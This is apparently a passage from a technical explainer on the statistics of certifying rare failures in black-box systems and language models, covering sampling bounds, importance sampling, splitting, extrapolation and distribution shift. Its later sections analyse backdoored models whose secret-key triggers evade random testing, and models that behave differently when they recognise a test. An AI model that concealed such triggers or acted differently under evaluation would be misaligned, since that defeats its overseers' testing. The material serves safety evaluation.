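Håkan Younes objected strongly, first in a technical report and then in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (2005). One objection is that Sen and colleagues' program sometimes gives the answer with the higher p-value, even though a lower p-value means stronger evidence. Younes gives the example of a property that should hold in at least 1% of runs and holds in 5 of 501. Sen and colleagues' program would reject the claim with a p-value of 0.614, while Younes's version would accept it with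 a p-value of 0.562. Both programs give an answer even though neither p-value is evidence for it.

A tester can avoid this problem by giving an answer only when its p-value is 5% or less and otherwise saying "don't know". The chance of a wrong answer is then at most 5%, provided the recordings are a fair sample and the tester chose the claim beforehand. A fixed set of recordings may not contain enough evidence for an answer, but Younes and Simmons's method can keep collecting runs until there is enough.

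Another objection is that recordings may end too soon. Suppose the claim is that a system has at least a 90% chance of reaching a certain state within 100 seconds, and the true chance is 63%. All 100 recordings stop just before 50 seconds, by which time 39 of the runs have reached the state. If the tester discards the 61 unfinished runs, every remaining run is a success and the false claim appears well supported, with a p-value of 0.016. But the full runs could have produced anywhere from 39 to 100 successes, so the tester can't tell from these recordings whether the claim is true. Younes's version calculates the p-value for both extremes.

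The most serious objection concerns requirements that contain one probability inside another. In one of Sen and colleagues' examples, a robot should have at least a 90% chance of reaching its goal in time, while always having at least a 50% chance of contacting its base soon. To check the 50%, the tester needs many examples of what happens after each state the robot passes through. Sen and colleagues take these from every recording that passes through the same state.

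This is valid only if the system is a Markov chain, meaning that its future depends on its current state and not on how it reached that state. Otherwise, the tester can use only recordings with the same history up to that point, and there may be just one. In the technical report *“Black-Box” Probabilistic Verification* (2004), Younes called this part of the method "just plain wrong" for another reason. It treats a p-value, which describes one set of results, as a limit on how often the test would accept a false claim.

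The Markov assumption is also doubtful for many AI agents, because an agent's next action can depend on everything it has read and done so far. Two agents looking at the same web page may behave differently if they arrived there in different ways. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a test of whether recorded agent runs fit a Markov chain. One part compares how long successful runs took with what the chain predicts, and an agent passes that part if the difference isn't statistically significant. With few recordings, even a large difference may not be significant, so passing is weak evidence for the assumption.

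Younes was right about the hidden assumptions, but agreed that recorded runs can be useful when the tester has nothing else. The improved method for fixed recordings also has no error guarantee set in advance. Younes describes it as complementary to the sequential method, which is the better choice whenever the tester can simulate the system.

### Two recent certificates

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify that a system is likely to stay within a set of safe states for one more step. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works or how the disturbances are distributed, but must measure the system's state before and after each step. The disturbances must also be independent from one step to the next.

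A certificate might state with 99% confidence that, from at least 99% of the safe states, the system has at least a 99% chance of being safe one step later. To support this claim, it is enough to show that a step from a randomly chosen safe state has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the safe set. If more than 1% of the safe states each had more than a 1% risk of leaving, the overall chance would be higher than 1 in 10,000.

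Wu and colleagues do this by fitting a barrier function, a score that is negative outside the safe set and zero or positive inside it. The score must not fall too quickly in any sampled step. They then use the scenario approach, which limits how often a solution fitted to sampled cases will fail on new ones. For a suitable (convex) problem with d adjustable numbers, a sample of

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + d)

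is enough to keep the failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. With ten coefficients in the barrier function and one further adjustable number, the example certificate requires about 312,000 sampled steps. Their alternative based on VC dimension allows more general barrier functions but needs about 7.4 million for the same one.

This kind of certificate does not need the barrier function. The procedure accepts the system exactly when every sampled step ends in a safe state, because a score of zero throughout the safe set then meets all the conditions. The ordinary clean-record formula therefore gives the same certificate after 46,050 steps. The barrier function is more useful in another version of the method, which sets a separate risk limit for each state.

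Wu and colleagues also consider repeating the step several times from each sampled state. This can help when new states are hard to obtain but the tester can easily return to an earlier one. With one permitted choice of settings, their formulas reduce the number of states to about 3,900 but require 12,040 repeats from each, for a total of about 46 million steps. They acknowledge that using Hoeffding's inequality makes the result conservative. A direct binomial calculation gives the same certificate with 482 states and 300 repeats from each.

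The certificate covers only one step. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying it at each step, but this gives a much weaker guarantee over a long period. Even if every state the system visited had a 99% chance of leading to another safe state, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 100 steps would be only 37%. The system might also spend most of its time in the 1% of states that the certificate leaves out. Methods that cover longer periods usually need extra knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states.

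Ghosh and André (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, check whether a system might have entered an unsafe state during a past run, using a log with gaps and imprecise measurements. Their program simulates random runs and keeps those that agree with every entry in the log. If it finds an unsafe run among these, it reports the system as unsafe. If it collects K matching runs and all are safe, it reports that a randomly chosen matching run is safe with probability at least c.

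The program chooses K so that (1 − c^(K+1))/c^(K+1) reaches a high target, such as 100,000. For c = 0.99, this takes 1,145 matching runs. Ghosh and André call the ratio a Bayes factor, but it equals the posterior odds under a uniform prior, so the result depends on that prior just as Laplace's rule does.

This certificate covers the whole period of the log but not later operation. It assumes that the tester can simulate the system accurately, that every log entry includes the true state within its margin of error, and that the tester knows how likely each matching run is. In their experiments, Ghosh and André assumed that all matching runs were equally likely. An unsafe matching run shows that the system could have been unsafe given the log, but the real run may still have been safe. Long and precise logs may also take a lot of computation to check, because very few random simulations will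 match every entry.

### Correlated and hostile disturbances

Dependence between runs is more harmful than dependence within a run. Suppose an agent relies on an online service that is down on 1% of days, and the agent fails every task on those days. A tester who does all 2,995 runs on one day has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The usual formula would then give a limit of 0.1%, although the average failure probability is 1%. Days correspond to boxes here, so the tester needs 299 independent days without a failure to support even a 1% limit. Zhou and colleagues note that gradual changes in how a provider runs a model, or reuse of stored answers, would also break the independence that their calculations assume.

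When a system is tested in simulation rather than in its conditions of use, the tester has to choose the distribution of disturbances. The resulting bound applies only to disturbances that follow that distribution.

If an adversary chooses the disturbance, the average over w no longer gives the risk. Suppose an agent fails after reading one in a million of the texts that might appear on a web page. The failure probability is one in a million if the text is random, but 100% if an attacker finds one of those texts and puts it on the page. Random sampling can't rule out such texts unless the tester tries every text or knows something about how failures are spread among them. Wu and colleagues think guarantees against every disturbance are generally infeasible for black-box systems over more than one step.

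The risk also depends on what the attacker knows about the system. If each of 100 boxes fails under a different disturbance, an attacker who knows which box is in use can always make it fail, but one who doesn't has only a 1% chance of choosing the right disturbance.

Some attackers can't choose the disturbance but can keep trying random ones until one works. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a random box from the flaky fleet has a 63% chance of causing a failure. For a random box from the mixed fleet, the chance stays at 1%, because a box that withstands the first attempt will withstand them all.

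## How much testing rare failures require

By the rule of three, lowering the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many tests without a failure. The table shows how long the tests take when one system runs them one after another.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests needed | At one test per second | At one test per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
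| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 35 days | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 95 years | 342,000 years |

Running 1,000 copies at once divides the times by 1,000, but the number of tests stays the same.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must have a failure rate below one per billion hours. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot show that complex software meets this requirement.

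Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten copies, about as many as most budgets allow, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

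Faster testing helps only if the system handles few inputs in service. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure probability per input has to be below 3 in 10^15. If a program handled only one input an hour and the tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure would fall to 32 years. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and the tester also has to check every answer.

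Engineers had also hoped to extrapolate from how a program improves as they repair it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even assuming, generously, that the trend would continue.

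Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by updating a prior. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer who began with no useful knowledge about it should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. That is an even chance of lasting as long again. Even odds on a billion more hours would therefore take a billion clean hours, or 114,000 years.

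Prior knowledge can replace some of this running time, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had enough prior knowledge. A good record with earlier products made in the same way raises confidence in a new one only modestly. They attributed the problem to a "paucity of evidence" and did not expect better statistics to solve it. One practical answer is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure.

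Other writers later said the pair had set a fixed limit, so that no one could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The failure rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and computers had become much faster. A simulator running 1,000 demands a second would complete three billion in 35 days. The main doubts would then be about the simulator and the program that checks the results, and more runs would not remove them.

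### Test miles for self-driving cars

The classical method requires 275 million death-free miles for a comparison with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Cars twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

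Measuring a failure rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see about 96 failures. At the death rate for human driving, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur approaches the cost of testing through the likelihood ratio. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at rate p or at some lower rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. After n clean prompts, the ratio is

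[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

The new odds in favour of the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by this number. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. The strongest result in favour of safety is no failures on as many prompts as the budget allows.

Kaur's main example uses the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, to compare a harm rate of one in 1,000 with a rate of one in 2,000. A clean record is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. One harmful answer among the 520 shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, so an evaluator who started with even odds would be 61% confident in the higher rate.

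If harm is more common, its absence is more surprising and the clean record is stronger evidence. The two results carry equal weight when p is about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts and a comparison with half the rate, this is one in 750. At that rate, either result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.41.

When the higher of the two rates is above one in 375, a single harmful answer favours the lower rate, as a clean result does. A model with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a single one favours the alternative of 0.5% by a factor of 6.8. Kaur points out this reversal, but also presents the 1% case as one where a clean result has 1.4 times the evidential weight of a harmful answer. This comparison is misleading because both results favour the lower rate. The higher rate must be between one in 750 and one in 375 for a clean result to outweigh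 a harmful answer that favours the higher rate.

These results depend heavily on the choice to compare a rate with half that rate. In the table, the higher rate stays at one in 1,000 and the lower one varies.

| Lower rate | Shift towards it after 520 clean prompts | Shift away from it after one harmful answer in 520 | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10,000 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 23,004 |
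| 5 in 10,000 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.60 | 6.3 | 2,558 |
| Zero | 1.68 | Rules it out | 2,302 |

If the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, one failure rules that model out, and a clean record doesn't carry equal weight at any harm rate. Comparing a harm rate with half that rate makes sense when assessing a claimed improvement, but someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may care about a different pair of rates.

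The budget limits how rare a harm the evaluator can investigate this way. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean record can shift the odds between a given rate of harm and half that rate by a factor of two only if the higher rate is at least one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

A factor of two may not be enough. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds. To justify release, the clean record then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is one in 10,000.

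### An audit of eight evaluation suites

Kaur also applied this kind of arithmetic to eight widely used suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite rather than measuring any model's rate, so the results differ only because the suites differ in size.

A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of a clean record on 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. None is large enough to keep the chance below 5% for a harm rate of one in 1,000. A model with that rate would have a 73% chance of a clean record on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a 59% chance on AdvBench and a 12% chance on the largest suite. Neither these figures nor the upper confidence bounds involve a comparison with half the rate.

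In Kaur's figures for comparing two models, if one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite can therefore be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate but too small to show that the next model is better.

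The smallest and largest suites measure something other than harmful answers, so their sizes indicate little about how well current benchmarks can detect such answers. The smallest, XSTest, measures how often a model wrongly refuses its 250 safe prompts. The largest is a set of multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

A tester who can't do millions of runs needs other information, such as where failures are likely. Importance sampling uses this knowledge to draw dangerous cases more often than they would normally arise, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. A case with probability D(x) under the original distribution and D′(x) under the new one has weight D(x)/D′(x).

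Suppose severe gusts affect one flight in 10,000 and a drone crashes in 10% of them, but never otherwise. Its failure probability is one in 100,000. A tester simulates 1,000 flights and puts severe gusts in half of them. About 50 flights crash, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001.

The typical error is about 14%. Ordinary random testing would need around five million flights to do as well.

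The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the drone also crashes in one calm flight in 10,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. Its true failure probability is then 0.00011. The tester simulates only 500 calm flights, so there is a 95% chance that none of them crashes. In that case the estimate would be about 0.00001, one-eleventh of the true value, and its calculated error would still look small.

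A black-box tester can use importance sampling for anything they draw at random themselves, such as inputs or simulated gusts, because they know how likely each draw is both in real use and in the test. It is harder to use for random choices inside the system. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method, which requires the model's weights, alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. It then collects answers from this unsafe version and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it.

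Angell and colleagues' experiments show why a single answer per prompt can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always output its most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. Importance sampling produced similar estimates to ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

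Rewording a request also made a large difference. For one request about belittling people, the estimated probability that another model, Phi-4, would give a harmful answer was five in a trillion. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised this to 1.5 in 1,000. Checking 10,000 ordinary samples could roughly confirm the second estimate but not the first, so the first relies entirely on the unsafe version producing the right kinds of harmful answer.

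### Reaching rare failures in stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those fails, the failure probability is one in 1,000. The tester estimates the probability of each step separately, starting new runs from the states reached by the runs that got furthest.

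In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting to estimate how often a model's reply reaches a chosen, extreme length, which can be expensive for whoever runs the model. Their program turns 200 random numbers into a short prompt. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those 100, under rules designed to make the new set representative of all prompts whose replies are at least as long as the shortest one kept. The program repeats this until enough replies reach the chosen length.

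In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first replies had at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words). The next two sets raised the threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, which gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced about one reply of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

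The method works from prompts and replies alone, but it needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure. Reply length works well because a reply has to reach 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. Splitting wouldn't help with the box whose lamp turns red after twenty left presses in a row. The lamp is green after both one press and nineteen, so the tester can't tell which runs got closer. The small changes must also be able to reach every important kind of failure. Otherwise, the program may test one kind thoroughly and miss a more common one.

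Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Their probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts the program generates. Building the prompts with a different small language model changed some results by up to a factor of 100. They advise using the figures to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

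### Finding a failure without measuring its probability

A tester who only wants to find a failure can search more freely. Corso and colleagues describe programs that score each simulated run by how close it came to failure and use the scores to choose what to try next. For a self-driving car, the score might be its smallest distance from another vehicle. If the search finds a failure, engineers can study it and fix the cause.

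The share of search runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure probability, because the search concentrates on dangerous scenarios. A search might find 50 crashes in 1,000 runs even if the car crashes only once in a billion ordinary journeys. If the tester knows how likely each crash scenario is in service, adding up the probabilities of the different scenarios found gives a lower limit on the failure probability. The sum is not an upper limit, because the search may have missed other crash scenarios.

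A search that finds nothing is useful evidence only if it would probably have succeeded against a bad system. Kaur gives the example of a team of expert attackers who would get a harmful answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

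The tester needs a source for these success rates, which replace the missing runs. Kaur suggests trying the same attack on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. This gives the first rate, provided the model under test is no harder to attack than the reference model and doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

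### Estimating what fuzzing has missed

Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. If a long campaign finds no crashes, the tester may want to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

One method comes from ecology. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. For software, a "species" can be a path through the code. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If a million inputs include 20 that each took a path no other input took, the estimate is 20 in a million. If every crash would involve a new path, this is also an estimated upper limit on the residual risk.

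If a fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed distribution, the clean-record formula gives a tighter upper limit of 3 in a million without any knowledge of paths. But many modern fuzzers are adaptive. They track which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and modify the inputs that reach new parts, so the trials are neither independent nor identically distributed.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimates of the chance of finding new behaviour are much too low for greybox fuzzers. As the fuzzer collects better starting inputs, its chance of reaching a particular bug goes up, but the estimate relies on earlier inputs that were less likely to reach it. The paper introduced corrected estimators. Even a perfectly corrected estimate would depend on the assumption that bugs lie on new paths, and a division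 that fails only when the divisor is zero may be on a path the fuzzer has already taken thousands of times. The estimate also describes the fuzzer's next input, which may look nothing like a user's.

### Forecasting the worst case from high scores

Extrapolation is an attempt to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that a model shows a certain behaviour when given that query. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will usually produce a harmless answer, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

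They convert each elicitation probability q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line. If the line has slope a and intercept b, the score that one query in n exceeds is

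−(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues use this as their forecast of the highest score among n queries in service.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries rises tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

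Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. Their longest extrapolations covered a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the gap between a typical evaluation and the billions of queries a popular model receives.

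Most of these tests also used more than black-box access. Jones and colleagues read the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model. A tester who sees only replies has to repeat each query many times to estimate that probability, and 100 replies can't distinguish one in 10,000 from zero. In a smaller experiment with 100 to 500 replies per query, the forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

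Angell and colleagues later used their importance-sampling estimates to make similar forecasts, which were accurate. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the results to the evaluation and 70% to the simulated deployment. This made the test easy because the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation, and both sets contained versions of the same requests.

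In a harder test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, collected real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

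Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that replace the missing runs. The line must stay straight well beyond the highest score in the evaluation, and the evaluation must include the kinds of input that cause the worst results in service. Drawing evaluation and service inputs at random from the same source doesn't guarantee the second assumption. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusually effective trick, a million prompts from users will contain about 100 of them, but an evaluation of 500 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will then describe only the ordinary prompts.

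Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, when the line really is straight, fitting it to the ten highest scores tends to give forecasts that are slightly too high. They propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely, instead of changing the forecasting method. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training. The training requires access to the model's weights and to scores for many inputs, so it is an option for developers but not for outside testers with only black-box access.

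## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

A bound from random testing applies to inputs that arise the way the tester drew them. To extend it to service, the tester needs to know how far the use distribution Q can differ from the test distribution D. Suppose no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ cD(x) for every x. Then

Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ c × Σ D(x) f(x),

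where f(x) is the chance that the system fails on input x. The left side is the failure probability in use, and the sum on the right is the failure probability in testing. The first is therefore at most c times the second.

In the customer-service chatbot example, a tenth of customers write in Spanish. If only 1% of the test questions are in Spanish and the questions are otherwise typical, a Spanish question is ten times as likely in use as in testing, so c = 10. After 2,995 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate in use is 1% instead of 0.1%. Getting back to 0.1% takes 29,956 clean tests. A chatbot that fails on 10% of Spanish questions and no English ones reaches the 1% limit, because it fails on 0.1% of test questions and 1% of customers' questions.

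If the test contains no Spanish at all, c is infinite and the inequality gives no limit. The tester can still separate the inputs that respect some chosen c from those that don't, and assume the worst about the second group:

failure probability in use ≤ c × failure probability in testing + Q(inputs that exceed c).

English questions make up all of the testing and 90% of the use, so c = 0.9. The limit is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 10%. Nearly all of it comes from the Spanish questions, and more English tests will not reduce that part.

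The ratio can also be finite but very large. If a user presses only the left button on the box with the hidden counter, the sequence of twenty presses that makes the box fail is 1,048,576 times as likely as under coin-toss testing. This exactly offsets the box's low failure rate in testing, so the box is certain to fail by the twentieth press.

The size of c has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system, because the test record doesn't show it. A tester who knows the ratio for each input can reweight the results, as in importance sampling, but can't do this for kinds of input that never came up in testing.

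### A fourth kind of box

Suppose the supplier also ships a fourth kind of box, which never fails in tests but fails in 10% of runs in use. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example if a box overheats in summer but is tested only in winter. The fourth kind has a prior weight of 0.1%, taken from the flawless kind, whose weight falls from 90% to 89.9%.

The table shows how much each group contributes to the average failure probability in use as clean test runs accumulate.

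| Clean test runs | The three original kinds | The fourth kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00109 | 0.000100 | 0.00119 |
| 100 | 0.000083 | 0.000102 | 0.000185 |
| 1,000 | 0.000035 | 0.000107 | 0.000143 |
| 3,000 | 0.000005 | 0.000111 | 0.000116 |

After 100 clean runs, the fourth kind contributes more risk than the other three together, and after 3,000 it contributes 96% of the total. Boxes of the fourth kind pass every test, as flawless ones do, so the odds between the two kinds stay at 1 to 899 however many tests are run. The probability of the fourth kind even rises slightly, because clean runs make the kinds that can fail a test less likely.

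The answer now depends almost entirely on the prior weight. A tester who started with 0.01 instead of 0.001 would get an average of about 0.0011 in use, no matter how long the clean test record was. Runs under conditions of use are far more informative. After 44 such runs without a failure, the weight on the fourth kind would fall by about 99%.

### Two models with the same record

Srivastava derives a lower bound on the tester's error for this problem. The box contains one of two models, and each answer receives a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1. The safe model has an average loss of ℓ₀. The unsafe model behaves identically except on trigger inputs, where its average loss is ℓ₁. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in use. The two models' average losses in use therefore differ by δL, where L = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀.

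The tester runs m random tests and estimates the average loss in use. Each test misses the triggers with probability 1 − ε, so all of them miss with probability (1 − ε)^m. When that happens, both models produce the same record and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. If the two models were equally likely to begin with, the estimate has at least a 50% chance of lying closer to the wrong model's loss than to the right one's. Being on the wrong side of the midpoint costs at least half the gap, δL/2. Multiplying the three factors gives

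(1 − ε)^m × 1/2 × δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This is an average over the two models, so the expected error is at least this large for at least one of them, whatever estimation method the tester uses.

Suppose m = 10,000, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. The unsafe model has a 90% chance of getting through all the tests without meeting a trigger, and the bound is

0.025 × 0.905 = 0.023.

If a tester observes no failures and reports zero risk, that estimate is correct for a safe model but 0.1 too low for the unsafe one.

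The bound could be twice as high. If both models get the same estimate, its errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so the average error is at least δL/2. This gives a bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, or 0.045 in the example.

The density ratio leads to the same conclusion. A trigger is δ/ε = 10,000 times as likely in use as in testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in testing is 0.0003. Multiplying this by 10,000 gives an upper limit of 3 on the failure rate in use, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

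Srivastava's theorem limits what a tester can learn from a given number of tests, but a tester can still find the trigger by running more. 300,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including a trigger for the unsafe model, and the bound falls to about 0.001. The bound stays at δL/4 regardless of the number of tests only when ε is zero, as with the fourth kind of box. Srivastava constructed the two models for the proof and acknowledges that the result doesn't imply that typical trained models behave like the unsafe one.

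### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who suspects a trigger would not keep drawing random inputs. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who can choose any input at all and base each choice on the earlier results. The proof scatters the triggers at random, so that every input has the same chance ε of being one and the answers to other inputs give no clue. However the tester chooses, m tests have at most a chance mε of hitting a trigger, and the worst-case expected error is at least

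(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the example this is about 0.000002, some 10,000 times smaller than the first bound. The share ε has replaced δ because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as they are anywhere else. The theorem therefore shows that a tester can't measure a tiny risk precisely, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show that a tester who chooses inputs freely can miss a large one. (Srivastava also states a version for triggers that only partly change the output, but the formula is mistaken. For a complete change it gives zero instead of the original bound.)

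A large error can occur only if conditions of use include something the tester can't reproduce. Srivastava's testers can't draw inputs from use. If they could, and triggers made up a tenth of those inputs, they would have a 95% chance of hitting one within 29 tests.

In the third theorem, the missing information is a secret key. The key reverses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without it. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. If each part is 256 bits long, a random input triggers misbehavior with probability 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77, and a tester without the key will practically never find a trigger. Someone with the key can calculate a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use can be a trigger.

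This works only if the tester also cannot compute the function in the forward direction. Otherwise the tester could pick a second part, calculate the first and submit the pair. Srivastava states this condition, but it makes the cryptography unnecessary. A long random password hidden in the model would defeat the same tester equally well if every input during use contained it, and it would not require an unproven assumption about one-way functions.

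The third theorem is therefore about deliberate backdoors, which are triggered by a secret key that ordinary customers don't have. Srivastava uses snow as an example of a natural trigger, rare in the test data but present on nearly every trip for a driver in a snowy region. A self-driving car that skids on snow does so without any secret key, so a tester who thinks of snow can test for it in an afternoon.

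### Looking inside with a probe

Srivastava's last theorem gives the tester white-box access. A probe reads the model's internals as it handles an input and reports whether the model is in its trigger state. The sensitivity, α₁, is the share of triggers that the probe detects, and the specificity, α₀, is the share of other inputs that it correctly passes. The quality of the probe is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

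which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses.

If the probe flags a share q of inputs drawn from use, the estimated share of triggers is

(q − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

Suppose 10% of inputs in use are triggers and the probe has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9% of inputs correctly and another 9% by mistake, so the flagged fraction is q = 0.18. The formula gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1, which matches the true trigger rate.

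According to the theorem, the tester can then estimate the average loss in use to within a margin r, with an error rate of η, from

(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

inputs from use and as many from testing. For this probe, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million of each. The rarity of triggers in testing doesn't appear in the formula.

However, the proof contains an error. The tester must also estimate the losses ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes does not account for how common the two states are. If the loss is always 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the correction gives 0.56 for ℓ₁ instead of 1. The estimated average loss in use is then about 0.012 instead of the true 0.1, and more data would not remove this bias. A tester could repair the formula by using the estimated share of triggers, but the stated number of samples would need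 a new proof.

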